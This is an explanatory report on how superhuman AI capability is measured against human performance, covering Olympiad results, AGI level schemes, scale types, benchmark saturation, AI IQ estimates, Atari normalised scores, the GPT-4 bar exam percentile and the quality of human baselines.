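# How superhuman AI capability is measured and compared with human performance

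## What it means to measure capability beyond the human range

Measuring AI capability means setting an AI system tasks, scoring its performance, and using the scores to compare it with other systems, its predecessors or people. Most of the methods, including school and professional examinations, reading tests and programming problems with known solutions, were developed when people still did the tasks better than machines. AI systems now match or beat the best people in some of these domains. The same methods still produce scores there, but it is much less clear what those scores mean.

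The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2026 is a good example. It is the most prestigious mathematics contest for people under 20, with six problems worth a total of 42 points. Of the 666 contestants in Shanghai, seven scored 42. So did two AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu says the rules banned human help and the organisers graded the answers. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four more models and reported that each scored 42.

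The two announced systems both scored 42, the maximum, so their scores don't show which is better at mathematics or by how much. They could be equally capable, or one could have barely solved the last problem while the other could handle mathematics far beyond any Olympiad. Earlier scores don't help either. The best AI score rose from 28 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026) to 35 in 2025 (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). The latest rise was also seven points, the value of one problem, but the size of the improvement in ability is unknown because no higher score was possible. A harder test leaves more room to measure differences. In June 2026, a few weeks before the Olympiad, the top model got 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen research-level problems, and Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI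 at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians. That result reflects only one month, but a stronger model could have scored higher on First Proof.

### Better than whom?

Writers use "superhuman" for several different comparisons. The weakest is with the average person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the word, in quotation marks, for models "eclipsing the average human accuracy" on a test. Sometimes the people tested make little effort. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked at language tests on which systems had beaten "humans" and found that the humans were often crowdworkers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one reading test. They point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, by contrast, had to play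 Garry Kasparov.

The typical expert is a more demanding standard, followed by the best individual, the best team, and humanity as a whole. Groups can exceed the limits of one person's time and memory by dividing up the work, so a system that beats every individual chemist might still lose to a good chemistry department. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) addresses the collective comparison when it asks readers to imagine many AI systems, each well above the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating closely. Yet its table of terms applies "super-human" to a general-purpose system that does roughly all intellectual tasks "at or beyond expert level". That definition covers far more tasks than beating the world champion at one thing, but sets a lower standard for each.

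From here on, this report uses "superhuman" in the strict sense of *better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions*, except where a source uses it differently. The two Olympiad systems don't meet that standard, because they tied with seven teenage contestants in a contest that professional mathematicians may not enter.

The best-known attempt to put such comparisons in order came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, graded systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their scheme has one axis for generality, narrow or general, and one for performance. Above a Level 0 for ordinary software, the performance levels are these:

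| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen |
| 4 Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until a later revision) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
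| 5 Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | the chess engine Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold |

"Skilled adults" is the *reference population*, the group against whom a score is ranked, and the choice of group can greatly change the ranking. Morris and colleagues would rank a system's English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program that writes contracts better than half of all lawyers is at the 50th percentile among lawyers, but presumably somewhere near the 99th in the broader sample. *A Definition of AGI* uses a third standard, the "well-educated adult".

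The scheme is least helpful at its top level. Everything that beats all humans goes into Level 5, so a chess program that just edges out the world champion shares a level with one that would never lose to the champion. Percentiles can't separate these programs either, because no system can outperform more than 100% of people. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 is also unclear. Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at Level 4, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from DeepMind, counts the same Go results as superhuman. The 2023 paper did not propose a benchmark that could settle such cases. The levels remain in use, though *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays a complaint by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that generality is treated as all or nothing on the other axis.

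Showing that a system is better than the best humans also requires finding the best humans, which is difficult in practice. Burnell and colleagues rate a system by the percentage of their human sample that it outperforms. They consider requiring it to match the sample's maximum, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify and that any practical sample will probably miss part of the human range. The best of 500 volunteers is far below the best person alive. Reading X-rays, for example, has no equivalent of the tournaments that have identified chess champions for generations.

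### What kind of number?

Even when the right people have taken the test, whether the scores support a claim like "twice as good" depends on what kind of scale they form.

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Someone who dips a hand into three tubs of water can rank them cold, warm and hot, and could label them 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 50 with no loss of information. An *interval* scale also gives meaningful differences. On a Celsius thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But the Celsius zero is a convention (the freezing point of water), so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and the 2:1 ratio disappears in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and the two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvin, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

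Ordinal, interval and ratio scales differ in how far the numbers can be relabelled without changing what they mean. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only *y* = *ax* + *b*, and a ratio scale only *y* = *ax*, where *x* is the original score and *a* is positive. A claim about capability is safe to make if it stays true under every relabelling its scale allows.

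Exam marks are easy to misread because they are a ratio scale for counting marks but not for measuring mathematical ability. A score of 42 is twice as many marks as 21, but it doesn't show twice the ability. A contestant who scores zero at the Olympiad was still good enough to make a national team, so a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability. The easiest problem is worth the same seven points as the hardest, so equal gaps in marks needn't be equal gaps in ability. Marks do mostly rank contestants correctly, so someone who scores 35 is probably better at Olympiad problems than someone who scores 21.

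Exam marks can support the claim that one system is "better" than another, because that claim requires only a ranking. Calling an improvement "a bigger leap than last year's" compares two differences, which requires at least an interval scale. "Twice as capable", like any percentage, requires a scale with a true zero. Stanford HAI rescales test results so that the human baseline is 100%, and explains that 105% means a model performs 5% better than the baseline. This is correct as a statement about marks, but the test lacks the zero point needed to make it a statement about ability.

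The claim that AI is "improving exponentially" causes the most trouble. It usually means that capability doubles every so many months, which requires a ratio scale. A looser version, in which each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's, needs only an interval scale. If the scale only ranks models, neither version has any meaning. Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 40 and 80, so that capability seems to double each time. Replacing those scores with 1, 2, 3 and 4 preserves the order but makes progress look linear. Two people who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential or linear may therefore just be assigning different numbers to the same ranking.

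### Ceilings, saturation and human baselines

A test's *ceiling* is the highest score it can give, and differences in ability above it do not show. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) reaches *saturation* when the leading systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same test as the AI system. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models past the human baseline may still be distinguishable from each other, so reaching that baseline does not necessarily mean a benchmark is saturated. If people average 70 and two models get 75 and 90, the test still separates the models. At the Olympiad, the best human score is also the ceiling, which is part of why the result there is so uninformative.

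Akhtar and colleagues tried to quantify saturation. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap to get *R*. Their index, exp(−*R*²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The count of 29 is less reliable than it looks. To stop very large tests from dominating, the study treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. A test with 10,000 questions therefore gets the error bars of one with 100, and wider error bars raise the index. Using the full *n* barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index can also be high when the top models have bunched together well below a perfect score, which the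 study calls stagnation. The study is therefore decent evidence about which tests are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that about half of them are saturated.

Developers respond to saturation by moving to other tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a mathematics test, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which notes that cost or positioning may explain some of the gaps. As a result, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common, and comparing them requires linking results from different tests.

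The human baseline can also shift with the test conditions. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about pictures and varied only how the people saw the pictures. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Whether the other seven models are "above human level" therefore depends on the viewing conditions, which benchmark reports almost never give. Many reports give no human baseline at all. Kang and colleagues found none in 52 of the 101 reports they audited, and a wider review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), counted 305 benchmark papers without a human baseline and 146 with one.

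### Three familiar yardsticks

A bare score means little to most people, so they translate it into something they already know. IQ is the obvious candidate because nearly everyone has some feeling for what 100 and 140 are like, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked that if an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. The most direct translation is a comparison with human performance. A score of 60% on an unfamiliar test is hard to interpret until the reader learns that specialists average 50%.

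Chess engines are the clearest case of machines far above every human, and people could keep measuring them after they had passed the champion. Manheim explains in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this is possible because the engines play each other and are rated on the results. A grandmaster playing an engine couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly stronger. Games between engines could show this, and they are how we know that the machines took about a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best people. Manheim, who reserves "superhuman" for systems *far* better than the top humans, doubts that this method works where there is no contest to win.

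How far these measures can be trusted above the human range depends partly on what defines their units and upper limits. An IQ point is based on the spread of scores in a human population, and a chess rating on the results one player can expect against another. A time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as a length of task, is based on the time human experts take. The examiners set the Olympiad's maximum score at 42, a percentile stops at the best person in the sample, and a rating depends on having opponents strong enough to compete.

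An AI system's strong result in one domain may not carry over to others. Among people, ability often does carry over to a degree, and readers tend to assume the same of machines. Stanford HAI's 2026 report contrasts two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading the time from analogue clocks, people were right 90.1% of the time and the best model 50.1%.

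## IQ scores for AI systems

An IQ, or intelligence quotient, gives a person's rank among other people, not an amount of intelligence. The average score is 100. The name comes from an older method, in which psychologists divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This method doesn't work for adults, whose scores stop rising with age, so modern tests report a *deviation IQ* instead.

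### From raw score to IQ

Suppose an adult solves 28 puzzles on a 35-puzzle test. To interpret the 28, the test's makers need a *norming sample*, a group that represents the general population and has taken the same test. Say it contains 2,000 adults, of whom 1,950 solved fewer than 28. The test-taker has then outperformed 97.5% of the sample. The makers next assume that ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, on which 97.5% of people fall below a point 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Finally, they set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.96, or about 129. As a formula:

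IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *p* is the proportion of the sample that the test-taker outperforms, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations.

This conversion preserves only the rank order of the scores. If the puzzles were harder and everyone solved five fewer, all the IQs would stay the same. The bell shape is also an assumption, so the 15 points from 100 to 115 needn't be the same amount of ability as the 15 points from 130 to 145. IQ is essentially an ordinal scale, even though its numbers look like those of an interval scale.

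Running the formula backwards shows how many people stand behind each score:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion |

The world has a little over eight billion people, so the top-ranked person alive would have an IQ of about 195. Only one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, so nobody's performance could show what that score means.

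Norming samples stop including people at much lower scores. A sample of 2,000 should contain about 45 people above 130 and two or three above 145, but probably nobody above 160. If the best person in the sample solved 33 puzzles, the data can't show whether solving 34 corresponds to an IQ of 150 or 165. High scores also depend on very few questions. According to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, only one or two questions may separate an IQ of 145 from 150, while several may separate 100 from 105.

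Bostrom's AI with an IQ of 6,455 is far beyond any of this. By the formula, it would be as rare as one person in a number about 39,000 digits long. In the passage in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bostrom argues that even if someone could establish that an AI had this IQ, we wouldn't know that it had the general intelligence of a normal adult. It might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that are extremely good at IQ questions but little else. This objection applies just as well to an AI with an IQ of 120.

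People in an online debate about a "300-IQ human" disagreed over whether such a number could mean anything. One commenter argued that it could only mean smarter than all but 1 in 10⁴⁰ people, and that because biology limits human brains, a person with an IQ of 300 would probably be no different from one with an IQ of 250 or 10,000. Another replied that a maize plant could have more protein than any previous plant, and standard deviations would still describe it. The first commenter answered that protein is measured in grams, whereas an IQ test is more like the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness and would put a mineral harder than all the others at the top, however much harder it was.

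Some parts of IQ tests do have natural units, though. Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, and digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them. In principle, one could calculate the digit span of someone 10 standard deviations above average and give an IQ of 250 to whoever achieves it. That would give meaning to scores above 195, but the same performance could score 250 under one method of extrapolation and 600 under another.

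### Models that take the Mensa test

The most widely reported AI IQs come from TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's website, which gives language models a free online test from the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society Mensa. The *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles, each worth one point, and a 25-minute limit. In the sample puzzle, the test-taker picks one of six shapes to complete a three-by-three grid. Wrong answers lose no points, so random guessing should score about six if every puzzle has six options. The test gives IQs only from 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway warns that it does not replace a professional test.

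OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of the 35 puzzles in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, and Lott predicted that AI systems would start to pass 140 in 2026. They passed it sooner than that. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, and Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro, from that December, at 147. In early April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026), from the same spring, has Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first place at 145.

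The scores of 147 and 150 exceed Mensa Norway's maximum of 145. TrackingAI averages each model's recent runs, but the average can't exceed 145 unless at least one run did. TrackingAI probably converts the number of correct answers to an IQ itself, using a curve that continues past 145. Neither outlet explains the discrepancy, and CryptoSlate had noted in 2025 that TrackingAI did not disclose its conversion. A person who answers all 35 questions correctly can't get more than 145 from Mensa Norway, so the extra points don't show that a model beat that person. The claim that GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than 99.96% of all people is based on the bell curve, not on a count of people.

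Models may have seen the Mensa puzzles, or discussions of them, during training, so Lott wrote new questions and kept them off the internet. On this offline test, which had 100 pattern-recognition questions by April 2025, o3 scored 116, 20 points below its public result. A harder test could explain part of the gap. But a uniformly harder test should lower every model's score by about the same amount, and in the same results Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped 9 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped 31. Prior exposure to the puzzles might explain these differences, but chance is hard to rule out because TrackingAI published no error bars for its seven-run averages.

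By July 2026 the best offline score had risen to 136. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a report from Taiwan, gives that score for several versions of GPT-5.6 and 130 for Claude 5 Fable. The GPT-5.6 models were the first to pass 130 on the offline questions. Lott's forecast of 140 had therefore come true early on the public test but not yet on the offline one. The identical scores could mean that the GPT-5.6 models had hit the test's ceiling, or that closely related models solve the same puzzles.

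A model's score can also depend on whether it receives the puzzles as images or as written descriptions, which text-only models need. In the April 2025 results, the text version of o1 Pro scored 122 on the Mensa test and the vision version scored 86. Someone who writes "a black circle, then two black circles" has already identified part of the pattern, so the two versions weren't taking quite the same test. Both tests also differed from the human one, in which a 25-minute limit is part of the difficulty. On the offline test, the text and vision versions of GPT-5.6 both scored 136.

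### Clinical tests

Psychologists usually assess adults with more than one type of puzzle. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), for example, has separate subtests for vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits, visual patterns and other abilities. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave much of the fourth edition of the WAIS to six models from 2024. They converted the questions into text or image prompts, and trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the usual criteria. The researchers left out the subtests that require hand movements, so there was no score for processing speed.

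The six models scored between 114 and 145 for verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 for working memory, where 150 is the maximum. For perceptual reasoning, which includes puzzles much like Mensa's, five of the six scored between 50 and 58, worse than 99% of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 81. Its verbal score was 145, and an average would hide this 64-point gap. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.6 among people, which is plausible, only about one person in a million would have a verbal score that far above their perceptual reasoning score.

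These results are out of date because models have become much better at visual puzzles. To track this progress, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built their own test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark. It has nine subtests similar to those in the WAIS, but they intended the questions to become far too hard for people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29% of the visual pattern questions right, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80%. Scores for finding what is missing from a picture rose less, from 53% to 80%.

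The memory subtests show how an IQ based on natural units can be very high for a simple task. The WAIS stops at nine digits, while the AIQ version goes up to sequences of 1,600, and the model has to pick the exact copy from four options. A text editor's search function could do the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successors got every question right. If adults can repeat about seven digits, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a span of 1,600 is more than 1,000 standard deviations above average. This gives an IQ of about 16,000, more than twice Bostrom's 6,455.

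### An IQ made from AI benchmarks

The website AI IQ, from the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, estimates models' IQs from their scores on existing AI benchmarks instead of giving them an IQ test. As VentureBeat described it in May 2026, the site uses 12 benchmarks in four groups: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. A curve for each benchmark converts a model's score into an "implied IQ". The site combines these into one IQ for each group and takes a plain average of the four. GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with about 131 each.

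Shea drew the curves by hand. He gave lower ceilings to benchmarks that are easier or more likely to have leaked into training data, so that a perfect score on one of them can't raise a model's IQ too much. Missing results also count against a model, and one with scores in fewer than two of the four groups gets no IQ. These are sensible precautions against overestimating a model's IQ. However, the ceilings also mean that Shea's choices determine the highest IQ any AI system can have on the site, because a model that answered everything correctly would receive a combination of those ceilings.

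More seriously, the site has no norming sample. An IQ of 136 should mean that about 1 person in 120 does as well, but no representative group of people has taken these 12 benchmarks, several of which are hard for specialists. The site's chart shows the best models rising from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026. Steeper curves for converting benchmark scores to IQ would have produced a rise of 100 points from the same results, and flatter ones a rise of 30.

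Averaging the four groups also leaves out an adjustment that human tests include. Being excellent at several things is rarer than being excellent at one, so WAIS scoring compares a person's combined score with other people's combined scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's four verbal subtests average out to the equivalent of an IQ of about 139, but its verbal comprehension score was 145. AI IQ has no human data to make this adjustment with. Averaging also gives a model with 160 in two groups and 112 in the other two the same 136 as a model with 136 in all four.

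Critics on social media complained about this loss of detail and about the calibration. Shea's site shows the shape of each curve but does not publish the precise formulas or the underlying data. According to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, the site calls human IQ a metaphor. Taken as a metaphor, the IQ score is a benchmark average in familiar units, and it can still put models in a reasonable order.

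### An IQ from the rarity of a contest result

The 2026 essay *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* takes a third route. It asks how rare a person would have to be to match an AI system's result, and reads the IQ for that rarity off the bell curve. Mathematics suits the method because its contests publish their results. The essay compares the number of Americans who reach each stage in a year with the roughly 4.1 million Americans born in a year. (The first stage in the table is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, and the others belong to the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

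| Result | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI system to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | o1, 2024 |
| Olympiad team place | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| Perfect Olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note-3.0, 2026 |

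Unlike AI IQ's numbers, these come from counting people, and the arithmetic is correct. But the method assumes that the ability is as rare as the result, so that nobody among the millions who never entered could have done as well. Many of them never heard of the contest, had no coach, or preferred to do other things as teenagers.

The result also depends heavily on the reference population. About 1 in 95 contestants at the 2026 Olympiad had a perfect score, which corresponds to an IQ of about 135 when ranked against the other contestants and 177 when ranked against everyone of the same age in the United States. Neither group is exactly right, because the contestants are among the best young mathematicians in the world and most people that age in the United States never took the exam.

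The IQ estimate is not very sensitive to errors in counting the people who could have achieved the score. If there were nine equally able non-entrants for every American with a perfect score, the rarity would fall to 1 in 820,000 and the IQ from 177 to 171. With 99 of them, the IQ would be about 163. The bell curve falls so quickly at this level that a tenfold error in the count changes the result by only six to eight points. The rough conclusion that few people could match the score is therefore quite robust, but a gap of a few points between two systems means little.

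Some gaps in the table come from the rules of the contest. A country can send only six people to the Olympiad, so the six in the second row reflects the limit on team size and would be the same even if 60 Americans were good enough. Most of the team wins gold, so a gold medal adds only one point of IQ. AlphaProof's 28 marks in 2024 therefore convert to an IQ of 170 and Gemini Deep Think's 35 in 2025 to 171, while the next seven marks, up to 42, raise the IQ to 177. The first seven-mark gain adds one point and the second adds six because of how many Americans had reached each stage, so the difference is not evidence that the second improvement in AI was six times as large.

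According to the essay, 177 is a minimum, and the method works only while some people can still match the machines. The best mathematician in a country of 340 million would get an IQ of about 187, and the best in the world about 195. Any system better than that person would be scored only as "above 195", however much better it was.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A short puzzle test is useful for measuring people because their abilities tend to be correlated. Someone good at visual patterns is, on average, also good at vocabulary and arithmetic. Psychologists call the single statistical factor behind much of this correlation the *general factor*, or *g*. Because of *g*, a person's score on 35 puzzles can support a rough guess about abilities the puzzles don't test, though MIRI points out that even in people *g* can't predict individual skills in detail. Whether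 AI systems' scores share a similar factor is disputed, and Gabriel Alfour argues that there is no such thing as an AI's IQ.

Test questions ordered by their difficulty for people may not be in order of difficulty for a model. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used increasingly rare words to make their vocabulary subtest harder, but the models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones. This isn't conclusive, because the models got 96% to 99% of the answers right, which left little room for a difference to appear.

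The algebra questions from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues are better evidence. One version describes balanced scales in words and the other shows them in pictures, with identical mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% in words and only 28% in pictures, so its low score on the picture version reflected its ability to interpret images more than its reasoning. They suggest that a deep limitation in the models' design favours language. In their newest result, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on both versions, which fits poorly with that explanation, at least for this task. They also warn against assuming that a test depends on the same mechanisms in a brain and in a model. In a digit span test, for example, a person has to hold the digits in mind after hearing them, while a language model still has them in its input.

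A high score still shows that a model can solve the kind of puzzle on the test. A model that solves 100 unpublished pattern puzzles is probably better at such puzzles than one that fails most of them. On the offline test, whose questions Lott had tried to keep out of training data, scores rose from 116 for o3 to 136 for GPT-5.6. But there is no evidence yet that a model's score predicts other things about it, as a person's score does to some extent. In 2025, CryptoSlate called the link between these scores and real-world performance uncertain, and higher scores alone can't show whether the link exists.

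The best argument for AI IQs is that they are easy to read. The commentator Thibaut Mélen found progress "much easier to understand" on AI IQ's chart than on another giant leaderboard, and VentureBeat argued that the alternative, dozens of tables in which each company picks its own tests, is worse. That may well be true for a buyer who wants to know roughly which models are near the top. But people may also use the familiar number to make comparisons that it can't support. o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test in April 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 136 on AI IQ in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test in July 2026, so a reader who knew only the number would conclude that AI had made no progress in 15 months.

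## Scores relative to human performance

The most basic way to score an AI system relative to humans is to give it and some people the same task and report their raw scores side by side. This is simpler than giving the system an IQ. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long documents, human experts with a 15-minute limit got 53.7% of the answers right and the best model got 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI.

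People often compress the two figures into one. Dividing the model's score by the experts' gives 107%. But the questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%, and a *normalised score* subtracts this from both sides:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The "agent" is the AI system. Random play scores 0% and the human baseline scores 100%. On LongBench v2, the model scores 100 × (57.7 − 25) / (53.7 − 25), or 114%. The same answers therefore put the model ahead of the human baseline by 4 percentage points when the raw scores are subtracted, 7% when they are divided, and 14% on this normalized scale.

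Evaluators also use percentiles and win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the system's work to a person's.

### Thousands of percent at Atari

Normalised scores became popular in research on Atari video games, where researchers wanted a single program that could learn dozens of games. Points aren't comparable across games, since a perfect game of Bowling scores 300 and a good game of Video Pinball scores millions. Researchers therefore normalised each score against a human tester's and took the mean or median over all the games.

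The result depends heavily on the tester. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, list a score of 15,721 for random play at Video Pinball and 17,668 for the tester, who was barely better than chance. A program that scored 100,000 would get

100 × (100,000 − 15,721) / (17,668 − 15,721) = 4,329%

Despite its high percentage, the program scored far below the human world record of 89,218,328. If the record holder replaces the tester in the formula, the program gets 0.09%. On the tester's scale, the record holder would get about 4.6 million percent.

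The tester was weak at most of the games, though Video Pinball is an extreme case. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the tester's scores as a beginner's, and the median world record is about 4,400% of that baseline. The mean is 99,300%, but Video Pinball alone accounts for more than three-quarters of it, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of 200% against the tester but 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in two games. The developers of a later program claimed superhuman performance after it outscored the tester in all 57 games of the usual set, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected the claim for the same reason. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) uses a stricter measure, the number of games in which a program at least equals the world record. This count can't produce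 scores of millions of percent, but it ignores how far a program exceeds the record.

World records are also hard to compare with program scores, because the record holders often played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a program that never dies scores roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so several programs that survived to the limit had almost the same score. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow beat the record in three games instead of one, but its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record. (Both medians are below 4.2% because their tests used stricter training rules.) The time limit therefore explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the records. Game points aren't proportional to skill, so a median of 4.2% doesn't mean that Rainbow had 4.2% of the record holders' skill. It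 is safe to conclude that the best people still outscored Rainbow in nearly every game.

### The bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. GPT-4 had 298 points out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out who those test-takers were. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and the closest match was a chart from the February 2019 sitting of a similar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July. Martínez compared a score of 300 with four groups:

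| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 300 |
|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | 90th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 70th |
| First-time test-takers | 64th |
| People who passed | 48th |

GPT-4's score was slightly lower, so Martínez put it at the 68th percentile in July, the 62nd among first-timers, and the 45th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at the 15th percentile of those who passed. The Illinois figures come from published charts. The percentiles for the other two groups are rougher because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 reject the re-analysis, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

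The right comparison group depends on the question. Judging whether GPT-4 could have qualified as a lawyer doesn't require a percentile, because a score of 270 is enough to pass in most states that use the exam. For a comparison with practising lawyers, the obvious group is people who passed. GPT-4's score was about average among them, though that doesn't make it equivalent to an average lawyer. Using February test-takers is hard to justify for any purpose.

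The score of 298 is also less certain than it looks. The original graders, who were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, compared GPT-4's essays with samples of good answers and did not report using an official marking guide. Martínez confirmed the reported score on the multiple-choice half, but found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. The tailored prompt moved GPT-4 from the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers to the 87th.

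The choice of comparison group matters much less near the top of the score range. A score of 350 is at the 94th percentile or higher in all four groups. But percentiles are also least informative there, because among first-time takers another 20 points raise the percentile only from the 96th to the 99th.

### The quality of human baselines

A baseline can mislead even when the people are well chosen. V\*, for example, tests whether a system can find small details in large photographs, and its makers reported human accuracy of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues tested people on a sample of 96 V\* questions, they averaged 60.6% at best, even with only two options to choose from. A model that scored 80% would be far above this second baseline but still far below the first. Participants in the second study couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

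Kang and colleagues point out that the published figure was meant only to show that people could solve the tasks. That is a reasonable use, but readers then treat the figure as the level of human ability, and they often can't check it. Of the 101 reports Kang and colleagues audited, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one mentioned a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. AI developers who follow it report the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. For example, people may have answered only the questions in their own field, while the model had to answer all of them. Developers also report a measure of uncertainty. In an invented example,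 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If a model scored 70%, its developer could say that it beat the average of these 15 experts, but not that it was better than such experts in general.

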